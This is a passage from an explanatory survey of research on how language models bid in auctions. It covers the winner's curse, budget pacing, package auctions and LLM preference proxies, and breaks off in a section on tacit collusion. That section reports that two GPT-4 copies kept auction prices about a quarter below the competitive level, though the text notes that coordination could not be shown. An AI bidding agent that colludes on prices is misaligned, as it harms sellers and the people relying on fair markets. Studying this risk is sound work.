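GPT-5 mini's private-value bids show that it can follow auction rules and do the algebra. In a common-value auction, a bidder also has to update its belief about the item's value before bidding, on the assumption that it will win.

Language models can fail in this process by forming a wrong belief or by not acting on a right one. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found both problems in games with hidden information, using the downloadable models Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. The models' internal representations of the hidden state of the game were more accurate than what they reported in words. Their actions also followed those internal beliefs less closely than they followed beliefs written out in the prompt. But acting on either kind of belief didn't consistently raise payoffs.

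*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) asked Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models for their beliefs during games that included a simplified form of poker. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the correct belief and 1 is no overlap, the models' beliefs were between 0.25 and 0.29 away from the correct one. A player that ignored its opponents' moves and never updated its beliefs would have been only 0.17 to 0.23 away. A bidder with that weakness would struggle with the winner's curse, because correcting for it depends entirely on what the bidder can infer from its rivals' lower bids.

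Those models are smaller and weaker than GPT-5 mini, and neither study tested auctions, so this explanation is only one possibility. The wording of the prompt may also be responsible. Shah and colleagues tell each bidder its "perceived value for the prize", and explain that this is a noisy measurement and that the true value is the same for everyone. A model that has seen many private-value auctions might treat a "perceived value" as its own value for the prize. Claude Sonnet 5 made a similar mistake in a second-price auction when a change of wording led it to use the first-price formula.

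### A test that would separate the explanations

A researcher could split the problem into steps and check the model's answer to each. Suppose an item is worth anything from 100 to 900, signals are off by up to 20, and a bidder in a three-person first-price auction sees a signal of 500. The researcher could ask four questions about this case, each in a separate conversation.

| Question to the model | Right answer |
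|---|---|
| What is the item worth on average, given your signal? | 500 |
| What is it worth on average if your signal is the highest of three? | 490 |
| The item is worth 490 on average if you win. What do you bid? | 480 |
| Here are the rules and your signal. What do you bid? | 480 |

A model that answers 500 to the second question can't do the reasoning. A model that answers 490 there and also bids 490 in the full auction has probably corrected for the curse but left no margin. One that answers the first three questions correctly and then bids 490 or more in the last can do the reasoning but only does it when asked, which a better prompt might fix. The wide range of values keeps the signal informative and makes the textbook formula valid.

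Running the same auction with different wording would test for a prompt effect more directly. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) did this with people. In one version, bidders were uncertain what the prize was worth, and in the other, they were uncertain how likely it was to pay out. The two auctions are strategically equivalent, so the bids should have been the same. In the first version, people tended to bid even more than a bidder who ignores the winner's curse would. In the second, they tended to bid less than the equilibrium, and the winner's curse was weaker. For people, the curse therefore depends partly on how the experimenter describes the uncertainty. If a model's bids also changed between the two versions, the description would be causing at least part of its error.

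A model can also appear to reason badly because of how researchers ask for its answer. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, researchers asked Phi-4-mini-reasoning for its bid while its reasoning section was still open, and it closed 42% of the gap between its performance without reasoning and a calculator's. When they ended the section before asking, it closed 84% of the gap with the same reasoning text. Researchers running a common-value test should therefore try more than one way of asking for the bid before they attribute errors to the model's understanding of the auction.

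## Can they manage a budget over many auctions?

In the auctions covered so far, each sale was independent and a bidder could always pay what it bid. A company's buying agent usually has a fixed sum and a list of things to buy. Spending on one item leaves less for the next, so an item's real cost includes what the money could have bought later. In the best-known test of bidding on a budget, from 2023, GPT-4 tracked its money almost without error, but a program that followed one simple rule beat most models.

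### Why a limited budget changes the right bid

Suppose Ana has $100, and a seller offers two paintings one after the other in ascending auctions. The first is worth $100 to her and the second $120. Her last rival for the second painting will drop out at $70, so she can gain $50 from it if she still has at least $70 when it comes up.

| Price of the first painting | Ana's total profit if she buys it | Total profit if she lets it go |
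|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 + 50 = 130 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 50 |

If the first painting's price is 20, she can afford both paintings. Above 30 she has to choose, and above 50 she earns more by waiting for the second. With plenty of money she would keep bidding on the first until the price reached 100, its value to her. With her limited budget she should stop at 50, which is that value minus the profit of 50 she would give up on the second painting.

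Ana usually won't know what the second painting will sell for. If it is equally likely to sell for 70 or for more than she has, waiting earns her 25 on average, and her limit on the first painting rises to 75. So she has to forecast her rivals' bids, even in a format where a bidder with enough money wouldn't need to, and staying in until the price reaches her value is no longer a dominant strategy.

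Rivals' budgets matter too. If Ben also has $100 and pays $45 for the first painting, he can't bid more than $55 on the second. Ana can therefore gain by bidding up a painting she doesn't plan to buy, though she risks having to buy it.

### How AucArena works

In *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a simulated auction house called AucArena. It sells ten invented items, such as "Widget A", with two at each starting price from $1,000 to $5,000. Each item is worth twice its starting price to every bidder, but the bidders don't know this. They get an estimate 10% above the true value, such as $2,200 for an item worth $2,000. The prompt warns them that the estimate may be wrong, but not in which direction.

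Chen and colleagues included the inflated estimates to reproduce the winner's curse. However, all the bidders overestimate by the same amount, so winning doesn't reveal that a bidder was more optimistic than the others, as it would in a common-value auction with separate signals. The setup instead tests whether a bidder leaves some room for error.

Three bidders start with $20,000 each, or $40,000 each in a second version. Step 1 happens once, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for every item.

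1. Before the first sale, the model reads its budget and the list of items in order, writes a plan, and rates each item from 1 (give it up if necessary) to 3 (top priority).
2. A program acts as auctioneer. In each round, every bidder except the current leader gives its reasons and then either withdraws or raises the bid by at least 10% of the starting price. The last bidder left pays its own final bid.
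3. The model writes down its remaining money, each bidder's profit so far, and who won what. The program corrects any mistakes.
4. The model revises its plan and its ratings for the remaining items, and the next sale begins.

The model under test always bid against two others, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo (both November 2023 versions). Chen and colleagues ran each combination of budget and item order ten times, with the items presented from cheap to expensive, from expensive to cheap, or at random.

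Nobody can calculate the right bid here, because it depends on how the rivals spend. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked the bidders by profit and converted the rankings into scores using TrueSkill, a rating system for online games. They also prompted bidders to seek the highest profit "compared to all other bidders", so a bidder could do better by lowering a rival's profit as well as by raising its own.

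### What the models of 2023 did

GPT-4 (June 2023 version) kept the best records. Only 0.21% of its bids and record entries contained an error, such as a bid above its remaining money or a wrong balance. Llama 2 13B made no invalid bids, but only because it withdrew every time. Since the program corrected the records after each sale, an early mistake couldn't carry over into later records. A company could give a real agent the same protection by keeping the accounts in ordinary software.

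GPT-4 also acted on its plans. The number of bids it placed on an item had a correlation of 0.63 with its latest rating of that item, compared with 0.37 for the rating it gave before the first sale. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the correlation with the latest rating was only 0.15. When three copies of the same model competed, the one that revised its plan generally did best. A copy that made a plan and never changed it sometimes did worse than one with no plan, especially with $40,000 to spend.

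GPT-3.5-Turbo often quit bidding with plenty of money left. In one case it had $15,000, and an item with an estimated value of $11,000 opened at $5,000. It withdrew because it judged $15,000 "not sufficient to make a competitive bid". GPT-4-Turbo bid sensibly and raised by small amounts, but it didn't try to make its rivals use up their money.

### Why a simple rule did so well

A program that did no planning beat most models in most settings. It raised the highest bid by the minimum each time and stopped after a fixed number of bids per item, set according to its budget.

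The design of the auction probably helped this rule. When money is tight, profit per dollar matters most. At starting prices, $20,000 earns a $20,000 profit whether it buys the two $5,000 items, the two $4,000 items and one $2,000 item, or the eight cheapest items. The best items are therefore those that sell for the lowest multiple of their starting price, whether cheap or expensive.

The minimum raise grows with the starting price, so a program that makes a fixed number of raises drops out at roughly the same multiple of the starting price for every item. Since every item is worth twice its starting price, the program also drops out at roughly the same fraction of each item's value. This rule comes close to a sensible spending policy without calculating anything. It would do much worse if starting prices were a poor guide to value, so its success is weak evidence that the models couldn't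 plan.

### Four students against GPT-4-Turbo

Chen and colleagues also recruited four graduate students, who took the third seat with a $20,000 budget. The table gives average profits, with the number of items won in brackets.

| Order of items | Student | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $7,237.50 (3.8) | $8,712.50 (5.0) | $3,325 (1.0) |
| Cheap to expensive | $10,862.50 (3.8) | $7,525 (5.0) | $2,875 (1.3) |
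| Expensive to cheap | $10,025 (5.0) | $8,287.50 (4.3) | $950 (0.5) |

The students did better than GPT-4-Turbo when the prices followed a pattern. They saved money when the expensive items came last, and bid hard early when they came first. GPT-4-Turbo did better in random order. Chen and colleagues attribute this result to people struggling with unpredictable values. But bidders knew the order and starting prices from the beginning in all three versions, so the random list was harder to plan around rather than unpredictable. With four people, a gap of about $1,500 could also be chance.

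The profits also give an estimate of how much money went unspent. The ten items are worth $60,000 in total, the same as the three budgets combined. In the cheap-to-expensive auctions, the bidders bought all ten and made a total profit of about $21,300, so they paid about $38,700 and left about $21,300 of their budgets unspent. When the items came in random order, GPT-3.5-Turbo won one item per auction on average. Even if that was always a $10,000 item, it paid no more than $6,675 and kept about two-thirds of its budget.

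Money left at the end earns nothing, so a bidder with money to spare should have stayed in whenever an item was selling clearly below its value. Over a third of the money went unspent, so this version of AucArena partly measured willingness to bid, which is a different skill from rationing a scarce budget.

### Repeating the test

In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) rebuilt AucArena in their own simulation software. With GPT-4-Turbo as the main bidder, the scores matched the original ones within a margin they had set in advance. This makes the 2023 results more trustworthy, but it doesn't show how newer models bid, because the bidders were the same models.

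Kuroki and colleagues also used GPT-4o to test what an agent needs for this task. An agent with no memory of earlier sales scored 38% lower than one that had this memory and was told to put profit first. An agent with the memory but not the instruction scored 8% lower, so most of the loss came from the missing memory.

### Newer models in a longer game

The closest 2026 test is a card game in which four players buy animals at auction, trade them, and score points for complete sets of four. In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) ran 242 games of 50 to 60 turns each. Players start with 90 coins and get no change when they pay, so a player who owes 60 and has only a 100-coin card pays 100. They receive more coins during the game, so money is scarce early and plentiful late.

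Müller and Müller tested seven low-cost models against three programs with fixed rules. The strongest program, TrackerAgent, records every card and payment it sees and bids just above its estimate of what a rival can afford. The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played only a few games. The first column comes from games against three of the programs, in which an average player would win 25%.

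| Model | Games won against the programs | Points per coin spent | Auctions with a bid above its own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% | 1.77 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 50.0% | 1.46 | 0.35% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14.3% | 0.74 | 0.47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7% | 0.70 | 0.49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% | 0.69 | 0.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0% | 0.23 | 1.20% |

TrackerAgent got 1.55 points per coin, second only to Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash also adjusted its spending to the stage of the game. Its bids averaged 0.26 times the value of a full set early on and 2.49 times near the end, when coins were plentiful and one more set could multiply its score. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite bid about 2.1 times the set's value throughout and ran out of money.

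A fixed rule therefore still beat most of the models, but this game doesn't favour the rule as AucArena does. TrackerAgent won by tracking public information that every model also had in its prompt. The models had to extract those facts from text, while the program received exact data, and they ran at low reasoning effort with a short limit on replies. In Visa Research's Bazaar, a sealed-bid test for merchants described in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), raising one model's reasoning effort often changed its profit more than switching to another company's model. Low reasoning effort may partly explain the weaker results in the table, and Müller and Müller didn't test frontier models at full effort.

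In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 22,500 each to buy stock in first-price auctions and resell it to shoppers. A bidder whose total bids exceeded its money got nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589 and GPT-4o made 7,619, while 13 of the 20 models made less than 2,500. One Qwen3 model earned nothing because it never submitted a valid bid. The profits also depended on resale prices and advertising slogans, so they don't show only how well a model spread its money.

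### What is a unit of bidding money worth?

In *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026), agents play a version of the board game Sidereal Confluence. Each turn, they trade resources, convert them into other resources, and then submit sealed bids of ships for colonies and technologies. The highest bidder chooses first, and each buyer pays its full bid. Agents can also trade ships for other goods, and the rules list a ship's value as about 1.

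Feng and colleagues report that agents often overprice ships. GPT-4o-mini gave three units of industry, worth 3, for one ship and called the deal highly favourable. Claude Opus 4 offered two units of food, worth 2, for a ship. Qwen-Plus asked for goods worth 5.5 for one ship. Feng and colleagues suggest that the models treat ships as precious because of the word's connotations and its role in the auction, and ignore the listed value.

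These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. A high price also isn't always a mistake. Ana's last dollar was worth far more than a dollar, because a budget of $70 rather than $69 for the second painting brought her a profit of 50. Similarly, an agent one ship short of winning a valuable colony should pay more than 1 for that ship. To show that a trade was a mistake, a researcher would have to work out what the extra ship could have won. The explanations are some evidence of mistakes, though, because the agents described these trades as fair or favourable at the listed values.

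The game logs also show a weakness in planning. In a typical case, an agent saved its resources and made reasonable choices each turn, but didn't buy productive assets early and had little to turn into points at the end. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did best in games between copies of the same model, though Feng and colleagues don't score the auctions separately.

### Too cautious, then and now

GPT-3.5-Turbo's early quitting was largely a limitation of that model, since GPT-4-Turbo kept bidding under the same rules. But newer models can also bid too cautiously. In Fradkin and Krishnan's software-repair auctions, GPT-5.2-pro won only 5.3% of the time, about as rarely as the underconfident GPT-5.2. Those auctions had no spending limit, so a need to conserve money can't explain the low win rate.

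Weaker models also left money unspent in *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a test with a much longer horizon in which 15 frontier models ran an online shop. The best strategy programmed by human experts earned more than twice the best model's average. That strategy keeps updating its estimates of demand and moves money to match, so it is much harder to beat than AucArena's rule.

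### Budgets in online advertising

An advertising campaign's budget has to last through a long series of auctions. Advertisers already have specialised programs for this, trained on records of past bidding. *AIGB-R1* (2026) compares such programs at budgets from half to one and a half times the usual amount. A method based on a language model beat a basic trained program but fell well behind the more advanced ones.

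*LangBP* (2026) instead splits the work between a language-guided planner, which decides the direction of bidding and how strongly to adjust prices, and a trained program, which places the bids. In a simulated advertising market, this combination scored 4.2% to 6.5% above the best competing method at all five budget levels. In a version of the market with sparser data, the gain was about 2.0% to 3.3%.

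## What happens when they bid for packages of items?

Items can be linked by their value as well as by a shared budget, when a buyer needs several of them together. For example, a phone company may want neighbouring radio licences so that its coverage has no gaps. Bidding is then harder than in any auction covered so far, and there is much less evidence on how language models do it. Most of the useful results are about a different task, in which a model asks a person what they want and reports it to the auctioneer.

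### A bidder who needs both licences

Suppose a seller offers two radio licences, A and B. Ana needs both to run her network, so the pair is worth 10 to her and either licence alone is worth nothing. Ben wants only A, which is worth 6 to him, and Cleo wants only B, which is worth 7 to her.

If the seller runs a separate sealed second-price auction for each licence, Ana has no truthful bid, because neither licence is worth anything to her on its own. Suppose she bids 6.50 on each, hoping that both rivals are weak. She beats Ben and pays 6 for A, but Cleo wins B, so Ana can't use A. Against other rivals, bidding 5 on each could also win her only one licence. Only bidding zero rules out a loss, but she would then miss the pair even if Ben and Cleo cared little about the licences.

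Selling the licences one after the other doesn't help. If Ana buys A for 6 in an ascending auction, she can't get that money back, and B is now worth the full 10 to her because it completes the pair. She outbids Cleo at 7 and has paid 13 for a pair worth 10 to her. She is right to carry on, since losing 3 is better than losing 6, but the licences would have been worth more to Ben and Cleo, who value them at 13 in total.

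A bidder who wants a package has to bid more for single items than they are worth alone, and so risks winning only some of them. Economists call this the exposure problem.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction

The seller can remove the risk by accepting bids on packages. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction does this and extends the second-price rule to several items.

1. Each bidder reports a value for every package it might want.
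2. The seller finds the division of the items with the highest total reported value. Here Ben and Cleo win, because 6 + 7 = 13 is more than Ana's 10.
3. Each winner pays for the harm it does to the others. That is the highest total value the others could have had without this winner, minus the total value they get now.

| Winner | Others' best total without this winner | Others' total now | Price |
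|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 10 (Ana gets both) | 7 (Cleo gets B) | 3 |
| Cleo | 10 (Ana gets both) | 6 (Ben gets A) | 4 |

Ben and Cleo each make a profit of 3, and Ana pays nothing. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy here, for a reason that becomes clear when one writes out the profit:

profit = (own value + others' total now) − (others' best total without this bidder)

The bidder's report cannot change the second bracket. If the bidder is truthful, the first bracket is the total that the seller maximises, so a false report can only lead the seller to choose a division where that total is the same or lower. If Ben reports 2 instead of 6, he and Cleo offer only 9, so Ana wins and Ben loses his profit of 3. If he reports 20, he still pays 3. If Ana reports 14, she wins both licences but pays 13 and loses 3.

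With one item, the VCG auction is the same as the second-price auction, where newer models nearly always bid their true value. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested only that single-item version, and it warns against reading too much into the guarantee that honest bidding is the best strategy. A theorem from the 1970s shows that no reasonable way of choosing among three or more alternatives makes honesty the best strategy in general, unless one person dictates the choice. The VCG auction is an exception because it charges money and assumes that each bidder cares only about value minus price, which is not true of a bidder with a fixed budget.

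The seller also has reasons to dislike the auction. It brings in 7, although Ana would have paid up to 10 for the pair, so she and the seller would both gain from a private deal at 8. Ben and Cleo could also collude by each reporting 10, in which case each would pay 10 − 10 = 0.

Reporting a value for every package is also a burden. Six items make 63 possible packages, and 18 items make 262,143, too many for anyone to value each one carefully.

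### Auctions that let prices do the work

Sellers of radio spectrum have mostly used a simpler format, the simultaneous ascending auction, which *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with incomplete information* (2024) describes as the preferred one for the past 20 years. Bidders bid on all the licences in the same rounds, and the auction ends when a round brings no new bids. Under the activity rules, a bidder that holds back too long loses the right to bid on some licences.

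Ana can now watch both prices, but she is still exposed. Suppose A is worth only 4 to Ben. He drops out at 4, so Ana must buy A at that price, while Cleo keeps bidding on B up to 7. Ana must then either pay 11 for the pair or stop early and be left with a useless licence.

The combinatorial clock auction also raises a price for each item, but bidders bid on packages. A package costs the sum of the current prices of its items, and the bidder gets all of it or none. Earlier bids remain valid. If Ana's bid of 10 for a pair of items is winning against bids of 5 from Ben and 5 from Cleo for one item each, Cleo can raise hers to 6, and the seller can combine it with Ben's old bid to get 11. Ana never risks winning only one of the items. But Ben and Cleo would each like the other to raise, which economists call the threshold problem.

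Kagel, Lien and Milgrom (2010) compared the two formats with students at Ohio State University. Each auction had one "global" bidder, who valued every item, and two "regional" bidders, who each valued half of them. Neighbouring items were worth more together than separately. The score below is 0% for an average random allocation and 100% for the best possible one. In simulations, computer bidders that always chose the most profitable package at current prices had reached 100% in the easy cases but not in the hard ones.

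| Items | Case | Combinatorial clock | Simultaneous ascending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | easy | 95.7% | 82.2% |
| 4 | hard | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| 6 | easy | 95.3% | 83.9% |
| 6 | hard | 92.4% | 90.9% |

Package bids helped a great deal in the easy cases and made no significant difference in the hard ones. Because of the exposure problem, people acting as global bidders lost money on average in three of the four groups of simultaneous ascending auctions, but they made a profit in all four groups of clock auctions. The threshold problem also appeared in the clock auctions, where about a quarter of losing regional bidders could still have made a profit by continuing to bid, compared with about 7% of losing global bidders.

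People also bid on only a fraction of the possible packages. In the six-item clock auctions, the global bidder bid on an average of 17.6 of the 63 packages over the whole auction. A follow-up, *Ascending prices and package bidding* (Kagel, Lien and Milgrom, 2014), found that bidders labelled "global" tended to bid for everything and those labelled "local" for their own region, even when another package was more profitable. This helped when the best allocation matched the labels and hurt when it split the items between the global bidder and a local one. Any version of this experiment with language models should vary the labels, because one rewording of the second-price rule badly misled Claude Sonnet 5.

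### Models as package bidders

A model in a package auction can bid with values it has been given, which takes strategy, or find out what the packages are worth to a person and report that, which takes interpretation.

The closest thing to a direct test of strategy is *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory*, a 2024 workshop study by Zhu and colleagues. They had GPT-4 bid for several items in simultaneous, sequential and menu-based formats. Judging by the names, it bid on all the items at once, on one after another, and on packages from a list. If so, a bidder like Ana would be exposed in the first two formats but not with a menu. Comparing the formats could then show whether GPT-4 overpays when exposed or gives up too soon.

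The abstract reports no results for these auctions. It mentions "fresh empirical insights" but gives only the scale of the whole project, more than 1,000 auctions for less than $100, and it mostly describes auctions of single items. In the 2025 successor, Shah and colleagues list only experiments with a single prize, although they say their software can handle several goods. The earlier study therefore supports no claim about how well GPT-4 bids on packages, let alone how newer models do.

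The card game by Müller and Müller gives indirect evidence on models from 2025 and 2026, because players buy the animals one at a time and only complete sets count. The score is the total value of the sets multiplied by their number. A player with complete sets of dogs (160) and sheep (250) has 410 × 2 = 820 points. Three cows add nothing, but a fourth completes a set worth 800 and raises the score to 1,210 × 3 = 3,630, so the player is in the same position as Ana, with larger numbers.

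SetRaceAgent, a program with a simple rule for this, bids hard for cards that bring a set closer to completion and ignores animals it can no longer complete. It ranked above five of the seven language models. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, completed 3.96 sets per game on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fewer than 1.7. Some of the weaker models raised bids against themselves. But players can also win missing cards through trades, so an unfinished set isn't a total loss, and Müller and Müller do not report how much money each model spent on sets it never finished. The game therefore shows that many models buy badly when items belong together, but not how much of that is due to exposure.

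### Several channels in one auction

Tests with many identical items are more common, and most of them avoid the exposure problem. In Zheng and colleagues' auctions, each bidder names a quantity and a price for each good. The seller fills the highest-priced bids first until the stock runs out, so a bidder may receive only part of its order. This does little harm, because a shopkeeper who gets only 60 units can still sell those 60. The hard part is dividing the money among the goods, since in the sample prompt the whole stock costs 39,950 at the minimum prices, about 1.8 times what the bidder has.

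Lotfi and Ghrayeb (2026), in *Strategic Bidding in 6G Spectrum Auctions with Large Language Models*, study a setting closer to package bidding. They simulate a base station that sells 6 radio channels per round to 16 vehicles. Each vehicle bids a price per channel for the number of channels it needs and gets all of them or none. The VCG rule determines the winners.

The highest price per channel doesn't always win under such rules. Suppose one vehicle wants 4 channels at 3 each, a second wants 3 at 2.50, and a third wants 3 at 2. The first offers 12 in total, but its win would leave only 2 channels, too few for either rival. The other two can both get what they want and together offer 13.50, so they win. Leaving aside the minimum price, the second vehicle pays 12 − 6 = 6 and the third pays 12 − 7.50 = 4.50.

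Sixteen vehicles bid for channels over 20 rounds. One used GPT-5 mini to choose its bids, one always bid its true value, and the other 14 followed a rule that lowers bids towards the last price and raises them after each failure. When every vehicle received new money each round, GPT-5 mini won about as often and earned about as much as the truthful bidder. Lotfi and Ghrayeb take this as agreement with the theory. However, the new money each round was close to 1.20, the minimum price of one channel, while a channel was worth between 1.00 and 3.50. If the budget capped the bids, the two bidders could hardly have differed.

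The other condition gave each vehicle a budget of 15 for all 20 rounds, enough for about 12 channels at the minimum price. On average, the truthful bidder won its last auction around round 4, the shading rule around round 12, and GPT-5 mini around round 17. GPT-5 mini also earned the most, because its rivals ran out of money and prices fell. It paced its spending sensibly, but the prompt, in this condition only, told it to "maximize cumulative utility while never exhausting the budget before the last episode". Neither rival strategy takes the remaining budget into account, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-5 mini would do against a simple program that spreads its money evenly.

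When all 16 vehicles used GPT-5 mini, the base station's profit was much lower than in a market of truthful bidders or rule-followers. This can happen without collusion, because bidders who save money for later rounds bid less now, and VCG prices depend on the losing bids.

*BLAST* (2026) also simulated spectrum trading, in which agents trade bandwidth with one another. In the version with varied agents, those run by language models completed 84 trades in first-price auctions and 54 in second-price ones, compared with 25 and 22 for agents that followed fixed rules. The gains in efficiency were mixed. Some of the extra trading occurred because the fixed-rule agents sell only when they own more than they currently need. A high number of trades also isn't a sign of good bidding, because a model that overpays trades a lot too.

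### Models that speak for a person

A real buyer of packages would have to value dozens of them and write the values in a form that an auctioneer's software can read. In a VCG auction the buyer would need to do nothing more, because a bidder can't do better than reporting accurate values. A language model might do much of this work by turning a short conversation into a list of values.

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, using a package auction in which each person has a proxy, a program that questions them and deals with the auctioneer on their behalf.

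1. Each proxy sends a list of packages with values. Its person can win at most one of them. A package that isn't on the list counts as much as the most valuable listed package inside it.
2. The auctioneer's software finds the division with the highest total value. It sets each person's price for a package equal to the value on that person's own list.
3. Each proxy checks whether its person is content with the result at those prices.
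4. The proxy of anyone who isn't content updates its list, and the process starts again. It ends when everyone is content.

The prices in step 2 expose errors in the lists. Suppose the proxies guess too low and list 4.50 for Ben and 5.25 for Cleo, while Ana's list is correct at 10. Ana wins because the other two bids total only 9.75. But Ben now sees licence A priced at 4.50 and Cleo sees B at 5.25, which are bargains for them. They object, their proxies learn the true values of 6 and 7, and in the next round Ben and Cleo win the licences.

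The baseline is a standard learning procedure without a language model. When a person objects, the proxy asks which package they would rather have and what it is worth. It then removes the items one by one and asks whether the value changes. If a third licence, C, is on sale and Ana names all three, the proxy asks five questions to learn that only A and B matter to her: which package she prefers, and what ABC, BC, AC and AB are worth.

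Huang and colleagues built several proxies on GPT-4o mini (July 2024) and counted how many exchanges each person needed before the auction reached 75% of the highest possible total value.

| Proxy | Exchanges per person |
|---|---|
| Standard learning procedure | 10 |
| The model chooses which question to ask | about 10 |
| The model also guesses the values of all other packages | 4 |
| The same, after one open question in plain language | 2 |

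The gain came from guessing what a person would probably pay for packages nobody had asked about, and from asking an open question at the start. Choosing the questions well did not help. To avoid overbidding, Huang and colleagues cut every guess by 25%. This can cause the error in the example above, where the proxies' values for Ben and Cleo were 25% too low and Ana's was correct, but the later rounds can fix it.

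Quick guesses alone don't reach the best result, so Huang and colleagues also built a combined proxy. It uses the language model for the first ten exchanges with the auctioneer, then switches to the standard procedure and gradually phases out the guesses. It approximated people's values much sooner and still reached the best allocation, but it needed about ten more exchanges than the standard procedure alone to learn the values exactly.

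No humans took part. GPT-4o mini also played the 27 people, each from a written description of tastes in electronics, jams or scooters, with six items on sale. A proxy may guess its own model's answers more easily than a person's. Huang and colleagues checked part of this by having Gemini 1.5 Flash value packages from the same descriptions, and its values were broadly similar. The simulated people are therefore less dependent on one model, but they answered from a fixed and consistent list, while real people change their minds and leave things out. The 75% target is also less demanding than the same score would be in the student experiments, because a random allocation scored 0% there but would already earn part of the total here.

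The auction also gives people a reason to lie to their own proxies. In the example, Ben pays 6 and Cleo pays 7, leaving them no profit, whereas they paid 3 and 4 under the VCG rule. As in a first-price auction, they would do better by understating their values. Huang and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully and leave strategic answers to later work.

### One paragraph instead of twenty questions

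*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to university courses. Students also want packages, since some courses complement each other and others overlap. But universities don't sell the seats, so they can't charge VCG prices. Without money, any method that is both efficient and proof against strategic lying has to let one student dictate. Course Match, a system used at Wharton and Columbia Business School, instead comes close to both goals by giving students nearly equal budgets of artificial money.

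Students tell Course Match how much they value each course, and can add bonuses or penalties for pairs of courses. In a laboratory test, they made little use of these adjustments and sometimes made obvious mistakes. An improved version therefore asks them to compare two schedules at a time and trains a small neural network on the answers. Soumalias and colleagues had a language model answer those comparisons in place of the students.

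1. The student fills in the usual form, which gives the neural network a starting estimate of the value of every schedule.
2. The student writes one paragraph about what they like, such as free Fridays or morning laboratories.
3. An algorithm picks two promising schedules whose ranking is still uncertain.
4. The language model reads the paragraph, lists how each schedule fits it, and names the better one.
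5. The network updates its estimates, and steps 3 and 4 repeat at no effort to the student.

The language models gave the right answer in more than 71% of comparisons, but they were wrong quite often. Soumalias and colleagues therefore trained the network with a method that tolerates wrong labels. They proved that the student's true preferences minimise the training error as long as more than half of the answers are right. The method doubled the gain compared with standard training.

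With one paragraph per student, the value of the schedule a student received rose by 19.3% over the form alone, and 74% of students were better off. The improved version that questions students directly raised the value by 14.2% in the same simulation, after each student had made 20 comparisons. The network's estimates stayed rough. Its rank correlation with true preferences implies that it put about 69% of schedule pairs in the right order, up from 63%. For the best tenth of schedules, which matter most, the share rose from about 56% to 64%.

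These students were also simulated, though more carefully. Their error rate on the form was within one percentage point of the rate in the laboratory test. Llama 3.1 8B then described each student's numerical preferences in a paragraph without numbers. A model working from a complete list of someone's preferences will probably mention more of them than a hurried student would, although the gain persisted when Soumalias and colleagues made the paragraphs shorter. They also gave every course unlimited seats to measure learning alone. Each student received the five courses that the network rated best, so the 19.3% figure was measured without competition for popular courses or any reason for students to exaggerate.

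## Do repeated bidders keep prices low without talking?

In March 2024, two copies of GPT-4 kept the price about a quarter below its competitive level over hundreds of auctions. They did this under only one of two prompts, and the experiment can't show that they were coordinating. Nobody seems to have rerun the experiment on a newer model. The best recent evidence comes from price setting, where GPT-5.2 matches a rival's price cuts but doesn't reliably end up with high prices.

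Most of the auctions covered so far were single sales. A company that buys advertising space or materials often meets the same few rivals in the same auction day after day, so it can also bid in response to what a rival did yesterday. When rivals keep prices in their favour without any agreement or message, this is called tacit coordination. Sellers who can message each other, as in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), can agree on prices outright, which is overt collusion.

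### Why low bids can last

Suppose Ana and Ben meet every week in a first-price auction for a crate worth 10 to each of them, and a coin toss settles ties. If both bid 6, each wins half the time and earns 2 on average. But Ana could bid 6.01 and earn 3.99 for certain, and Ben could then outbid her by another cent. In a single auction, the only stable outcome is for both to bid 10, or a cent less, and earn almost nothing. Shading was profitable in the earlier first-price auctions because bidders didn't know each other's values.

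If both bid one cent every week, each earns about 5 on average. Either could take almost the whole 10 by bidding two cents, but that works only once if the other then bids 10 every week. Let d be the weight a bidder puts on next week's profit, so that a profit of 10 next week counts as 10 × d today. For an item worth v,

holding back: v/2 + d × v/2 + d² × v/2 + … = (v/2) ÷ (1 − d)

outbidding once: v now, and nothing afterwards

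Holding back is at least as good when (v/2) ÷ (1 − d) ≥ v, that is, when d is at least one half. The threshold is the same if Ana and Ben hold back at 6 instead of one cent, because the weekly profit and the gain from outbidding shrink by the same proportion. The threat is also believable, because Ben can't do better than bid 10 when Ana bids 10.

Other arrangements need more patience.

| Arrangement | Smallest weight on the next round |
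|---|---|
| Two bidders, full competition for good after a breach | 0.50 |
| Two bidders, full competition for two rounds, then low bids again | 0.62 |
| Two bidders take turns winning, full competition for good after a breach | 0.62 |
| Three bidders, full competition for good after a breach | 0.67 |
| Ten bidders, full competition for good after a breach | 0.90 |

When auctions come every hour or every week, the next one matters almost as much as the current one, so in theory even ten bidders could keep prices low. But if everyone knows which auction is the last, they will compete in it whatever happened before. The threat of competition there can't deter anyone in the auction before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier auction. Bidders must also be able to tell when someone breaks the arrangement. If Ben learns only that he lost, he can't tell whether Ana outbid him or won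 the coin toss. Taking turns avoids that problem, because he only needs to know who won.

### Learning programs that drifted to low bids

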